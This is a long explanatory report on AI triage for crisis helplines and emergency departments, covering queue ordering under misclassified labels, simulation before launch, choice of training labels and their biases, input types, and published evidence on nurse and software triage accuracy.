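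The order in which people are seen should depend on how long each conversation takes, as well as on urgency. Suppose one person loses 6 points an hour while waiting and needs a 90-minute conversation, and another loses 3 points an hour and needs 20 minutes. If the more urgent person goes first, the other waits 90 minutes and loses 4.5 points. If the less urgent person goes first, the other waits 20 minutes and loses 2 points. The less urgent person should go first, because the counsellor prevents more harm per minute of work that way. Multiplying the points each person loses per hour by the number of such conversations the counsellor could finish in an hour gives 3 × 3 = 9 for the less urgent person and 6 × ⅔ = 4 for the more urgent one.

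Some services will find it hard to tell a person in crisis that somebody with a smaller problem went first because it was quicker to handle. They can leave handling time out of the ranking, though this increases total harm. Where all requests take about the same time, handling time doesn't affect the ranking, and the most urgent requests go first.

A front-end has only probabilities to work with, not anyone's actual cost of waiting. It can use the expected cost instead, which Sun and colleagues calculate by averaging over the types of patient the person might be. Suppose one message has a 5% chance of describing a heart attack, which would cost 40 points an hour, and another has a 60% chance of describing a bladder infection, which would cost 2. Ignoring other possibilities, the expected costs are 2 and 1.2 points an hour. If both messages take equally long to deal with, the first goes first,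 although the second is twelve times as likely to need treatment. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the true chance of a heart attack were 1%, the second message should go first.

Suppose there are only two types of person, urgent and not urgent, and the rule puts urgent people first. Sorting by the probability of being urgent then gives the same order as sorting by expected cost, so the sum is unnecessary.

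Sun and colleagues mainly study whether finding out who is urgent is worth the staff time it takes. In their model, triaging everyone has the greatest advantage over triaging no one when the service is neither very quiet nor nearly overwhelmed, and triage is never worthwhile if it takes longer than a certain limit. If the helpline's counsellor spent 30 seconds skimming each message before answering any, the load would rise from 0.90 to 0.975 and the overall average wait would rise from 54 minutes to about four hours. A quick human skim is a good alternative to software only where staff have time to spare.

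### When some of the labels are wrong

If software can give everyone a probability, a service must decide whether to sort people into bands or rank them individually. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, by Argon and Ziya, compares the two. When harm grows steadily with time, each extra band lowers the total harm, and ranking everyone by probability does better than any number of bands. In their simulations with harm that grows with the square of the wait, however, the full ranking does poorly and two bands do well. Under the full ranking, newcomers keep going ahead of the same few people at the bottom, whose long waits become very harmful. The case for bands with arrival order inside them is therefore strongest where long waits do disproportionate harm, and it doesn't rest only on doubts about the software's precision.

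Doubtful cases can also have their own priority group. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* recommends a "mixed" group, ranked between the other two, for anyone whose probability of being urgent falls within an interval that depends on arrival rates and service times.

Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, look for the best order in which to handle cases when the harm from waiting accelerates and the labels contain errors. Their example is content moderation, where software labels online comments as toxic or not and a human reviewer reads them one at a time. Their system uses the software's known error rates to work out the mix of toxic and non-toxic comments under each label, and assigns the label that mix's average harm instead of treating every label as true. The reviewer then takes the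 oldest comment from whichever label group is adding harm fastest relative to the time a review takes.

Suppose harm on the helpline grows with the square of the wait and is 20 times as great for an urgent person as for a non-urgent person who waits equally long. Half of the flagged people are urgent, as are 1.2% of the unflagged. If urgent people have a weight of 20 and non-urgent people a weight of 1, the average weight is 10.5 for flagged people and 1.23 for unflagged people, a ratio of about 8.5. If the flagged person who has waited longest has waited 10 minutes, an unflagged person should therefore go ahead of them after about 85 minutes. A system that treated all flagged people as urgent and all unflagged people as non-urgent would use a ratio of 20 and make the unflagged person wait 200 minutes.

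Lee and colleagues tested the method in a simulation using real comments in ten classes. It closed about 30% of the cost gap between the naive system and one with perfect labels. They also compared 500 versions of their classifier and found that versions of similar accuracy could differ by 15–20% in queueing cost, and that a less accurate version sometimes had a lower cost. A buyer choosing between two vendors should therefore run both vendors' error rates through a model of its own queue. The method assumes that error rates and arrival patterns stay steady, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that breaking news or a coordinated flood of toxic posts could change both.

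Staff can correct some errors as they work. *Scheduling with Predictions* (Cho, Henderson and Shmoys, 2022) models a radiologist who learns partway through a scan whether it is truly urgent, and may set a non-urgent one aside to finish later. Doing so is worthwhile when waiting is so much worse for urgent cases than for non-urgent ones that the difference outweighs the work already done. A clinician answering written messages could also set a false alarm aside, but a counsellor in a live conversation mostly could not.

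### Priority that grows with the wait

Under a strict ranking, flagged people can in principle keep overtaking an unflagged person for ever. Accumulating priority prevents this. Everyone starts at zero and gains points for each minute they wait, but flagged people gain them faster, and the counsellor always takes whoever has the most points. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) cites research suggesting that some emergency doctors already work this way. In that research, a patient's chance of being seen rose faster as their wait neared the target time.

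If flagged people gain points 8.5 times as fast, someone who has waited 85 minutes without a flag is ahead of every flagged person who has waited less than 10. A flagged person who arrived at that moment would need about 11 minutes to overtake them, and the counsellor may well get to the unflagged person first. This protects everyone at the back of the queue, including urgent people whom the front-end missed, but it makes flagged people wait longer. By Kleinrock's formula for this system, their average wait on the helpline would be 13.0 minutes instead of 6.4, while the unflagged average would fall only from 64.4 to 63.0. Unflagged people benefit mostly by avoiding extreme waits, which has little effect on their average.

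Accumulating priority fails when the service is close to capacity. Oz and colleagues prove that as the load approaches 1, everybody's wait grows without limit, including the top group's. With 9.9 arrivals an hour on the helpline, flagged people would wait about 89 minutes under accumulating priority and 7 under strict ranking, because many unflagged people would by then have waited for hours and have about as many points as new emergencies.

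Oz and colleagues suggest raising the upper groups' rates as the load rises while leaving the lowest group's rate alone, or switching to strict ranking during a surge. Moving people up a band after a maximum wait has the same weakness, since half the list may pass the maximum on a bad day. A safer version would move them to just below the top band and have a clinician reread each message then. The reread might catch an urgent case that the software missed, which adding points would not.

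### Simulating the service before launch

A simulation can include the shift changes, evening peaks and impatient users that the formulas leave out. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation* (Chiang, Law and Yip, 2024) describes one built for Open Up, a free 24-hour text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. The program creates users one by one, puts them in a queue, and matches them with counsellors who work shifts, take breaks and handle several chats at once.

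Most of the inputs came from a year of the service's records. About a quarter of visitors refused the terms of service and never joined the queue. Chats with low-risk users averaged 50 minutes, and those with users at high risk or in crisis averaged 92. Under the rule of cost times service rate, a high-risk user should therefore go first only if each hour of waiting harms them nearly twice as much as it harms a low-risk user, which is presumably true of most people in crisis.

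Patience was harder to measure, because when someone gets an answer after two minutes, nobody knows how much longer they would have waited. Chiang and colleagues used survival analysis, which treats that person as willing to wait at least two minutes. They estimated average patience at about 4, apparently in minutes. Under their exponential model, only about 8% of users would still be waiting after ten minutes, so users ranked low in a queue like that would usually leave before getting an answer.

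They then replayed the actual arrival times of November 2020 in 1,500 simulated months. With 15 counsellors over four shifts, 37.0% of visitors reached a counsellor, close to the 38.1% who really did. Only after that check did they try changes:

| Scenario | Visitors who reach a counsellor |
|---|---|
| Existing staff (15 counsellors) | 37.0% |
| Average chat cut to 40 minutes | about 40% |
| Chats of people who have left removed from the queue | about 41% |
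| 24 counsellors, better matched to demand | 54.8% |
| Point beyond which more staff barely help | 64.1% |

The second and third changes need no extra staff. The third deals with what Chiang and colleagues call zombies, users who have given up but whose chats stay in the queue until a counsellor opens each one and files a form. The 54.8% is a simulated result, although the paper's abstract could suggest that the service achieved it. The paper also contradicts itself about Open Up's promise of an 85% chance of an answer within ten minutes. In one place it says the promise is met with existing staff, and in another it says the promise is met only at the 64.1% level.

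Predicting future demand went less well. One forecast for the same month was 5,544 arrivals, but 9,175 came. Chiang and colleagues suggest that repeat users account for the difference. That would make them 40% of traffic, but they were 29% in the service's own records. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the forecast was wrong.

Open Up had already switched off its chatbot triage, so the simulation served people in order of arrival and cannot show what a ranking would have done. Adding one takes little more work:

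1. Collect several weeks of records, including when each person arrived, when staff first answered, how long the conversation lasted and when unanswered people left. Reproduce the current waits and departures before changing anything.
2. Mark each simulated person as urgent or not, with longer conversations for urgent people if the records show them. Flag them at random according to the front-end's measured sensitivity and specificity.
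3. Send the same people through two queues, one in order of arrival and one ranked, as Thompson and colleagues do with medical images. Any difference in a person's wait is then due to the ranking and not to a busier day.
4. Report the average wait, the wait that one person in twenty exceeds, and the share who leave unanswered. Do this separately for urgent people with a flag, urgent people without one, and everyone else.
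5. Repeat the run with a fifth more arrivals, with one counsellor off sick, and with sensitivity ten points lower than the vendor reports.

The first group to check is urgent people without a flag. If most of them leave before anyone answers, their recorded waits will be short, and the launch will look successful on a dashboard that shows only average waits.

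## Choosing what the system should predict

To build a triage front-end, developers need thousands of real people marked as urgent or not. They take old records, pick one column as the reference label, and adjust the software until its scores match that column as closely as possible. The software learns to predict whatever the column contains, such as the triage level a nurse would write or whether an ambulance would be dispatched. No service records how much worse each person would have become per hour of waiting, so developers have to choose a substitute. A better algorithm can't make up for a poor substitute, because it will only predict that substitute more accurately.

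Even for "heart attack", developers must choose what the system should predict. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) treats the definition as a question about data, not physiology. The software might predict a raised level of troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases, or a particular change on an electrocardiogram, which are separate columns in the dataset.

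### Four kinds of label

| Label | What it measures | What it misses | Whose bias it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse's level | A nurse's judgment on arrival | Whatever the nurse overlooked | The nurse's |
| Counsellor's rating after the conversation | Risk as it looked once the person had talked | Risks nobody asked about; people who left before anyone answered | The counsellor's |
| Later action, such as sending an ambulance | What staff decided to do | Danger that staff missed or managed to defuse | That of staff and their protocols |
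| Later outcome, such as intensive care or death | What happened to the person | Harm that prompt care prevented; pain | That of whoever gave or withheld care |

The nurse's level is the easiest label to get, and the nurse assigns it at the point in the visit when a front-end would work. But software that copies nurses will copy their mistakes, including the undertriage of critically ill patients that Sax and colleagues found. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) also warns that nurses may score Black and White patients differently for the same problem.

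A counsellor who rates risk at the end of a conversation knows far more than a nurse does at the start of a visit, but the rating is still noisy. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text line based in Utah. Four reviewers reread the 65 test conversations in which the software and the counsellor disagreed. They sided with the software in 15 of the 32 that it had rated as lower risk. For the 33 that it had rated as higher risk, the paper is inconsistent. Its table shows the reviewers siding with the software in 13, but its text implies about 20. Either way, the reviewers overruled the counsellor in roughly half of the disagreements. Counsellors often handle several chats at once and may forget to record a risk. Nobody reread the conversations in which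 the software and the counsellor agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain unknown.

SafeUT also tells counsellors to rate the conversation as a whole. Someone who arrives in danger and leaves calm may therefore get a low rating, even though a front-end should have put them first.

A label based on a later action, such as whether an ambulance was sent, is less a matter of opinion. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) used this label with data from Crisis Text Line, a US service. There, a supervisor may call the emergency services if a texter is in immediate danger and the counsellor can neither calm them nor agree a safety plan. Two people who send equally alarming first messages can therefore get opposite labels if one has a more persuasive counsellor.

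The task was also easier than real triage, because Low and colleagues compared these cases with those of people who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or time frame, and left out everyone in between. Some of the most useful clues, such as how much the texter wrote relative to the counsellor, are not available when the first message arrives. Mentions of the police were another strong clue, perhaps partly because counsellors were already discussing a dispatch. The software needed about 64 messages to do as well as it did with the whole conversation, but a front-end often has only one.

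Outcomes come closest to what matters to a service, but death measures severity better than urgency. Software that ranks patients by their predicted risk of death will put dying patients near the top even when no treatment can help them. Admission to intensive care is partly an action rather than an outcome, because it depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed. A service can combine several later events, as Sax and colleagues did when they defined mistriage at Kaiser Permanente hospitals by the care patients later needed.

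A service that has already asked clinicians to pick out the urgent cases among old messages can also use their judgments as labels. These judgments are biased in their own way, but they are about urgency, which is what the front-end has to assess. Where the judgments don't match the outcomes, the service should find out why before it trains a model.

### When prompt care hides urgency

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people write to a practice about sudden heaviness in one arm. If they all waited four hours, 300 would come to serious harm. Staff recognise the danger and see 900 of them at once, of whom 18 come to serious harm. Of the 100 who wait, 30 do. The records therefore show a harm rate of 4.8%. Suppose also that 6% of people with an infected cut come to serious harm, and that staff don't hurry them. Software trained to predict serious harm from these records will rank the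 infected cut as more urgent than the heavy arm, even though waiting is more dangerous for people with a heavy arm.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this problem decision dependency, because past decisions affected the outcomes in the data. Let X be what the service knows about a person, Y the recorded harm, and Y(0) the harm that would occur without prompt care. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded harm among people with the same X, which is 4.8% in the example. The front-end needs E[Y(0) | X], which is 30%.

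The simplest remedy is to train only on the people who waited. It works under two assumptions:

- Among people with the same X, those who waited would have been at the same risk without prompt care as those whom staff saw at once.
- For every X that the front-end will meet, some people waited.

Past triage decisions can make records a poor guide to the harm caused by waiting. If a nurse phoned everyone and let the 100 healthiest-sounding people wait, their rate of harm might be 5%, and the software would learn that figure instead of the 30% expected if everyone waited. If everyone with crushing chest pain goes straight in, the records don't show what happens when they wait, so clinicians should write a rule for these patients.

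The corrected figure doesn't measure urgency by itself, because urgency also depends on how people do when staff see them immediately. In the example, 2% of people are harmed with prompt care and 30% after a four-hour wait, a difference of 28 percentage points, or 7 points per hour of waiting. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) develops models that estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment, and applies them to the records of 4 million people in the UK. The paper's example is treatment for high blood pressure, and its method assumes that the modeller already knows what causes what. A triage version would treat an hour's delay as the intervention.

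The same problem affects tests of a finished system. If the front-end flags the man with the heavy arm and a prompt response saves him, a naive audit will record a false alarm. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that testing on everyone lets the treatment distort the outcomes, while testing only on untreated people gives an unrepresentative sample. Pausing the intervention or using the control group of a randomised trial avoids both problems, but few services would delay care for people with chest pain to carry out an audit.

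Services that have always answered in order of arrival are in a better position, because their records show what happened to people whose waits had little to do with how ill they were. They should save those records before they switch the ranking on, since they will not be able to collect more like them afterwards.

Teams that ask a language model to write the prediction code need to raise the issue themselves. Zhang and Coston gave prediction coding tasks to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a hint, none of the six older models handled the problem in the healthcare task, and the five newer ones handled it in 2% of responses. In another 40% of responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not properly fix it in the code. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses handled the problem correctly. For the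 newer models, a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough.

### When nobody knows the outcome

Test results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of heart attacks in 246,265 emergency visits. Doctors had tested only some patients for a blocked artery, so it was unknown whether the others had one.

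Many developers count untested patients as healthy. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with a serious infection, and doctors test 80 of the infected people in one group but only 60 in the other. Software will learn a risk of 8% for the first group and 6% for the second, although the true risk is 10% in both. Chang and colleagues looked for differences in testing at two US hospitals by pairing Black and White emergency patients of the same age, sex, complaint and triage level. In Boston, 10.3% of the White patients and 9.5% of the Black patients had a blood culture, while 17.2% of the White patients and 19.3% of the Black patients had a troponin test. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on which test defines the label.

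Leaving untested patients out is no better, because the software then learns only from people who already worried a doctor. Developers also can't safely fill in the missing test results with the software's own predictions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had electrocardiogram traces for some patients, which their main model did not use. When they added the traces, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. The doctors had evidently seen reassuring information that the main model did not use.

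The solution is to use an outcome that comes to light whether or not anyone ordered a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients over the next thirty days. Those with high predicted risk had major cardiac events at rates well above the level at which guidelines recommend testing, and a third of these events led to death. Doctors had therefore missed real danger, even though the software overstated it. As a second check, the researchers used chance differences in how often patients were tested on different shifts. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts with the most testing had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the following year, a reduction of 32%.

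Missed strokes also tend to become apparent later. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) identified missed strokes in Florida this way. Doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less.

A front-end's own advice can cause outcomes to go unrecorded. When it sends someone home with self-care advice, the service may never hear from them again, and so won't know whether they recovered, went to another hospital or died. The service has to contact a sample of these people to find out.

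### Predicting cost instead of illness

Cost is a tempting label because insurers record it for everyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of what can go wrong when a system predicts it. The paper examines commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

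The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The programme automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

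The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted its label, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of discrimination and barriers to getting care. The scores therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

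To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those whom the programme selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and compared the top 3% of patients under each:

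| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform acceptably on the usual measures, but the last selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. Doctors reviewed the scores, but this made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. It was 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

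The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost, while keeping the rest of the model the same, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The software in this study chose people for long-term support and did not estimate urgency, but triage has a close equivalent of the cost label in the resource counts behind ESI levels III to V. A front-end that learned from the tests and treatments patients received would also rank people lower if hospitals tend to do less for them. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* reports that Black patients discharged from emergency departments were less likely than White patients to have had the tests associated with their diagnosis.

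### What the software should read

The label determines what the software predicts, and the inputs determine what it can know about each person.

| Input | What it adds | How it can go wrong | How people could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Speed; staff can inspect the list | Misses rewording and negation | Type a word on the list |
| Free text | Details no form asks about | People leave out the crucial fact | Copy an alarming description |
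| Answers to fixed questions | The same facts about everyone | People misunderstand or click through | Guess which answers count |
| Vital signs | Danger a person may not notice | Faulty device or misread number | Easy if self-reported, hard in a clinic |
| Past records | Risks a person forgets to mention | Sparse for people who have had little care | Hard to do quickly |
| Voice | Breathlessness, slurring, distress | Bad lines; unfamiliar accents | Act distressed |

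Crisis Text Line first ranked texters with a keyword list. Low and colleagues give the standard objections that a list containing "suicide attempt" will not match "attempted suicide" and that it treats "not sad" and "very sad" alike. A language model can also recognise misspellings that people use to avoid keyword filters.

On the SafeUT conversations, a model that counted single words and word pairs distinguished higher-risk conversations from the rest almost as well as a neural network that took account of context (AUC 0.88 versus 0.90). The network caught 62% of higher-risk conversations and the word-counting model only 40%, but the word-counting model raised far fewer false alarms. Lowering the word-counting model's threshold would probably close much of the gap in sensitivity.

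Vital signs can reveal problems that descriptions of symptoms do not, as with the 28-year-old whose racing heart pointed to internal bleeding. Records can help before anyone has examined the patient. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* describes a stroke model that uses only routine data available on arrival, and reports that the model outperforms existing warning scores. It also notes that doctors are less likely to diagnose strokes in time in Black and Hispanic people, women and people in rural areas, so these patients' past records may understate their risk.

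The evidence for using voice is thin. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* (Su, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 164 of 525 calls to a hotline in north-west China, keeping only those in which the caller's risk was clear. With basic features such as pitch and loudness, the best model was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. With a richer set of features, accuracy reached 75%, and the model identified 76% of the high-risk clips. But human raters had already found the moments when callers talked about suicide, and the test excluded the unclear calls, for which a counsellor would most want help.

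Whatever inputs a service chooses, some people will lack data for at least one of them. A person with no medical record may still have illnesses, so the software should not lower anyone's rank because a field is empty.

### A trained classifier or a prompted language model

A trained classifier learns from the service's own labelled records and produces a probability. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, such as the ESI criteria, and needs no labelled records to start.

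The choice should depend heavily on how many good labels a service has. Low and colleagues sorted Reddit posts by type of mental health problem. A classifier based on an expert word list had an average AUC of 0.84 with 100 training examples, 0.88 with 300 and 0.93 with 4,000. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, now old models, both reached 0.91 with no training examples. A new service with few records would do better to start with a language model, while one with thousands of reliable labels may find a small classifier just as accurate. The classifier also always gives the same answer for the same message and can run on the service's own computers, so no messages go to an outside company.

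A language model still needs a reference label to check its answers against. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) compared the ESI levels from five models with human triage. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human level in 44.3% of cases, and all five came within one level in more than 82% of cases. But Gemini put only 1.6% of patients in level I, compared with 16.8% in the human data, and moved 78% of true level I patients to level II. This matters a great deal where only level I summons a team immediately, though it matters little if staff treat both levels alike. Newer models may match nurses more often, but that wouldn't show that the levels they assign are correct.

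A language model and a classifier can also work together. The language model can read the message and fill in a short form that records which arm is affected, when the problem started, and whether the patient has any trouble speaking. The classifier can then turn these answers into a calibrated probability. Staff can read the form, so they can spot mistakes more easily than if they had only a score.

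### When to ask one more question

Sometimes the message does not contain the answer, so no model can extract it. Low and colleagues note that people may not mention a symptom or say how severe it is. They suggest using a rating scale or asking a follow-up question. But each question takes time, and some people will give up before they finish.

A question is worth asking if a plausible answer would change what happens next. Suppose someone writes only that they have felt a bit off since this morning. The front-end estimates a 4% chance of an emergency and flags people at 10% or above. It could ask whether any part of the body feels weak, numb or heavy. If 8% of such people would say yes, and 40% of those are emergencies, then a yes raises the risk to 40% and a no lowers it to about 0.9%. Asking finds four-fifths of the emergencies in this group, with one extra message per person. If a question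 about smoking could only move the risk to 3% or 6%, the person would stay unflagged whatever they answered, so the front-end should not ask it.

When the first message puts someone above the threshold, the front-end should alert staff first and ask questions while the person waits. If someone below the threshold does not reply within a few minutes, a member of staff should look at the message, because the person may have collapsed rather than lost interest.

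## How accurate triage is in emergency departments

An emergency nurse can ask follow-up questions, take a pulse and see whether the patient looks grey, none of which is possible for a front-end that reads one message. Nurses still misjudge many patients, so a buyer should compare any claim about software's accuracy with nurses' record rather than with perfection.

### How often nurses misjudge patients

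The 2023 study by Sax and colleagues covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nobody could reread that many charts, so five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply to the records. They listed critical treatments, such as putting a patient on a ventilator or giving certain urgent drugs, and noted which ones counted as immediate because they came within an hour of arrival. The computer then compared each patient's treatment with the ESI level the nurse had assigned:

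- A level III patient who received any critical treatment counted as undertriaged, and so did a level II patient who received an immediate one.
- A level II or III patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as overtriaged.

Similar rules covered the other levels. When clinicians checked 200 random charts without seeing the computer's result, their judgments matched it 96% of the time.

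By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, with 3.3% triaged too low and 28.9% too high. The second figure overstates nurses' errors because every overtriage rule depends on a count of resources, and the records contain little about pain, distress or confusion. For example, if a nurse puts a newly confused woman in level II and the woman recovers after a single blood test, the visit counts as mistriaged even though the nurse followed the ESI correctly. Sax and colleagues also count a narrower group of "meaningful" errors, such as placing patients in level II or III who then went home without using any resources. About 7% of visits had meaningful overtriage and 1% had meaningful undertriage.

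For a front-end, the more important figure is sensitivity. Of the patients who received a critical treatment, nurses had placed 65.9% in level I or II. Specificity was 83.4%. Critical treatment was rare, at roughly 3% of visits, so only about one in nine patients in levels I and II received it. (The paper prints a positive predictive value of 3.3, which does not fit its own counts.)

Nurses assigned too low an urgency level to 60.9% of patients who needed an immediate lifesaving treatment. Of all patients who needed such treatment, 46.8% were placed in level II and 14.1% in level III or lower. The 14.1% figure is the better measure of danger in a department that sees level II patients within minutes, but 60.9% is better if those patients regularly wait an hour.

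Some of these errors look avoidable. Among level III patients who should have been in level II, the largest group needed one of the listed urgent drugs. In about half of those cases, the drug was concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of the patients who got it were taking insulin or a related diabetes drug. After adjustment for other factors, undertriage was 30% more likely for patients on these diabetes drugs and 37% more likely for those who had recently been in intensive care. Software can check a medical record for both risk factors faster than a nurse can.

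Undertriage rates varied threefold among the 21 departments, so software that improves on the nurses at one hospital may add nothing at another. Error rates also differed by race and sex. The study used version 4 of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association has since revised. It excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them, some of whom may have left because a nurse underestimated their urgency.

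### What undertriage costs in minutes

A triage error harms a patient only if it changes their care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, measured this effect at the same hospitals for three diagnoses: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection), and the type of heart attack that shows clearly on an electrocardiogram. They compared the time from arrival to each order for 5,929 patients, adjusting for age, symptoms, vital signs and other factors.

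| Condition | Nurses chose level III | Time to | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | 39.2% | Head scan order | 12.8 min | 15.2 min |
| | | Blood pressure drug order | 85.0 min | 118.3 min |
| Aortic dissection | 30.4% | Chest scan order | 37.2 min | 46.1 min |
| | | Beta-blocker order | 30.7 min | 48.3 min |
| | | Admission or transfer | 295 min | 359 min |
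| Heart attack | 16.1% | Electrocardiogram order | Under 5 min | Under 5 min |

The paper's summary swaps the two drug delays, so anyone quoting them should use the results section.

A 2.4-minute delay to a head scan is probably too short to matter. The extra 64 minutes before patients with a torn aorta reached definitive care is more worrying. In earlier studies, 0.5% to 2% of patients with the most dangerous type of tear died per hour after symptoms began, so an hour's delay could kill a similar proportion. But the study that found the delay did not measure deaths, and triage may not have caused all of it, because patients with unusual symptoms are hard both for the nurse to rank and for the doctor to diagnose. Statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this.

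The 731 heart attack patients whom nurses put in level III were not delayed, because these hospitals let triage nurses order a rapid electrocardiogram for anyone with suspicious symptoms. They got the test about as quickly as other heart attack patients. Bleeding around the brain and a torn aorta have no equally quick test, and scanning everyone who might have either condition would overwhelm the department. Only 45.8% of the patients with bleeding around the brain had headache recorded as a main complaint, and only 47.9% of those with a torn aorta had chest pain, so a front-end that relied on those two complaints would miss about half of each group.

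The study also revealed a weakness in the computer's labels. In a review of 50 charts, two of the physicians agreed with more than 95% of the undertriage and correct-triage labels, but with fewer than half of the overtriage labels. Many of the patients whose labels they rejected had arrived with a diagnosis from the ambulance crew and gone straight to a procedure, so they used almost no emergency department resources. Sax and colleagues dropped the overtriaged patients from the comparison. This fault can't explain much of the 28.9% in the earlier study, because it mostly affects level I patients, who made up 0.6% of those visits. But it shows that labels can look accurate in a general check and still be badly wrong for the sickest patients.

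### Software that advises the nurse

TriageGO has been in use at several US hospitals and is one of the few triage tools with results from live use. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. The software reads what the nurse records on arrival: age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems, and whether the patient came by ambulance. It then estimates three probabilities:

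- that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care;
- that the patient will need emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department;
- that the hospital will admit the patient.

If either of the first two is high enough, the software recommends level I or II. Otherwise the probability of admission determines whether it recommends III, IV or V. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and can overrule it.

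The main evaluation of TriageGO, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one health system. It compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days afterwards. Among patients who went on to need critical care, the share whom nurses had ranked as high urgency rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. The share did not improve significantly among patients who needed emergency surgery.

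Out of every 100 critical-care patients, nurses ranked about 17 too low, down from 21. The figures in Levin and colleagues' paper imply that the share of all patients in levels I and II also fell, from 27.3% to 24.9%. The share in levels IV and V grew from 23.9% to 35.4%, mostly because fewer patients were put in level III. The smaller share in the top levels makes the result more convincing than the rise in sensitivity alone, because nurses could also have caught more urgent patients by putting more people in those levels, without ranking them any better.

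The 78.8% baseline does not mean that these nurses were better than Kaiser's, who scored 65.9%. The two studies define critical illness differently.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. The first department started using the software in May 2021, so its "before" period fell in a pandemic winter, when the mix of patients coming to hospital was different. The three departments started at different times over nearly two years, which makes it less likely that one outside event explains all three changes. But each department also received training and extra attention with the software, which may account for part of the gain.

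The financial results call for more caution. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Visits rose by 9.6%, which Levin and colleagues attribute to capacity freed by the shorter stays, though some of the increase may be patients returning after the pandemic. They calculate that a full department whose throughput rises by 5% could pay up to $66.02 per visit for such a tool if most of the hospital's costs stay fixed as patient numbers grow. If costs rise in step with visits, the limit is $4.69. A buyer should ask which assumption a vendor used to estimate savings.

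The evaluators also have a stake in the product. Levin, Hinson and two of their co-authors work for companies in the Danaher group, which owns TriageGO's maker, Beckman Coulter. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) also lists Beckman Coulter among its authors' employers. That paper looks at results by race, and according to the training company AI CERTs, sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. The figures may still be right, but no hospital without a link to Danaher has repeated them yet.

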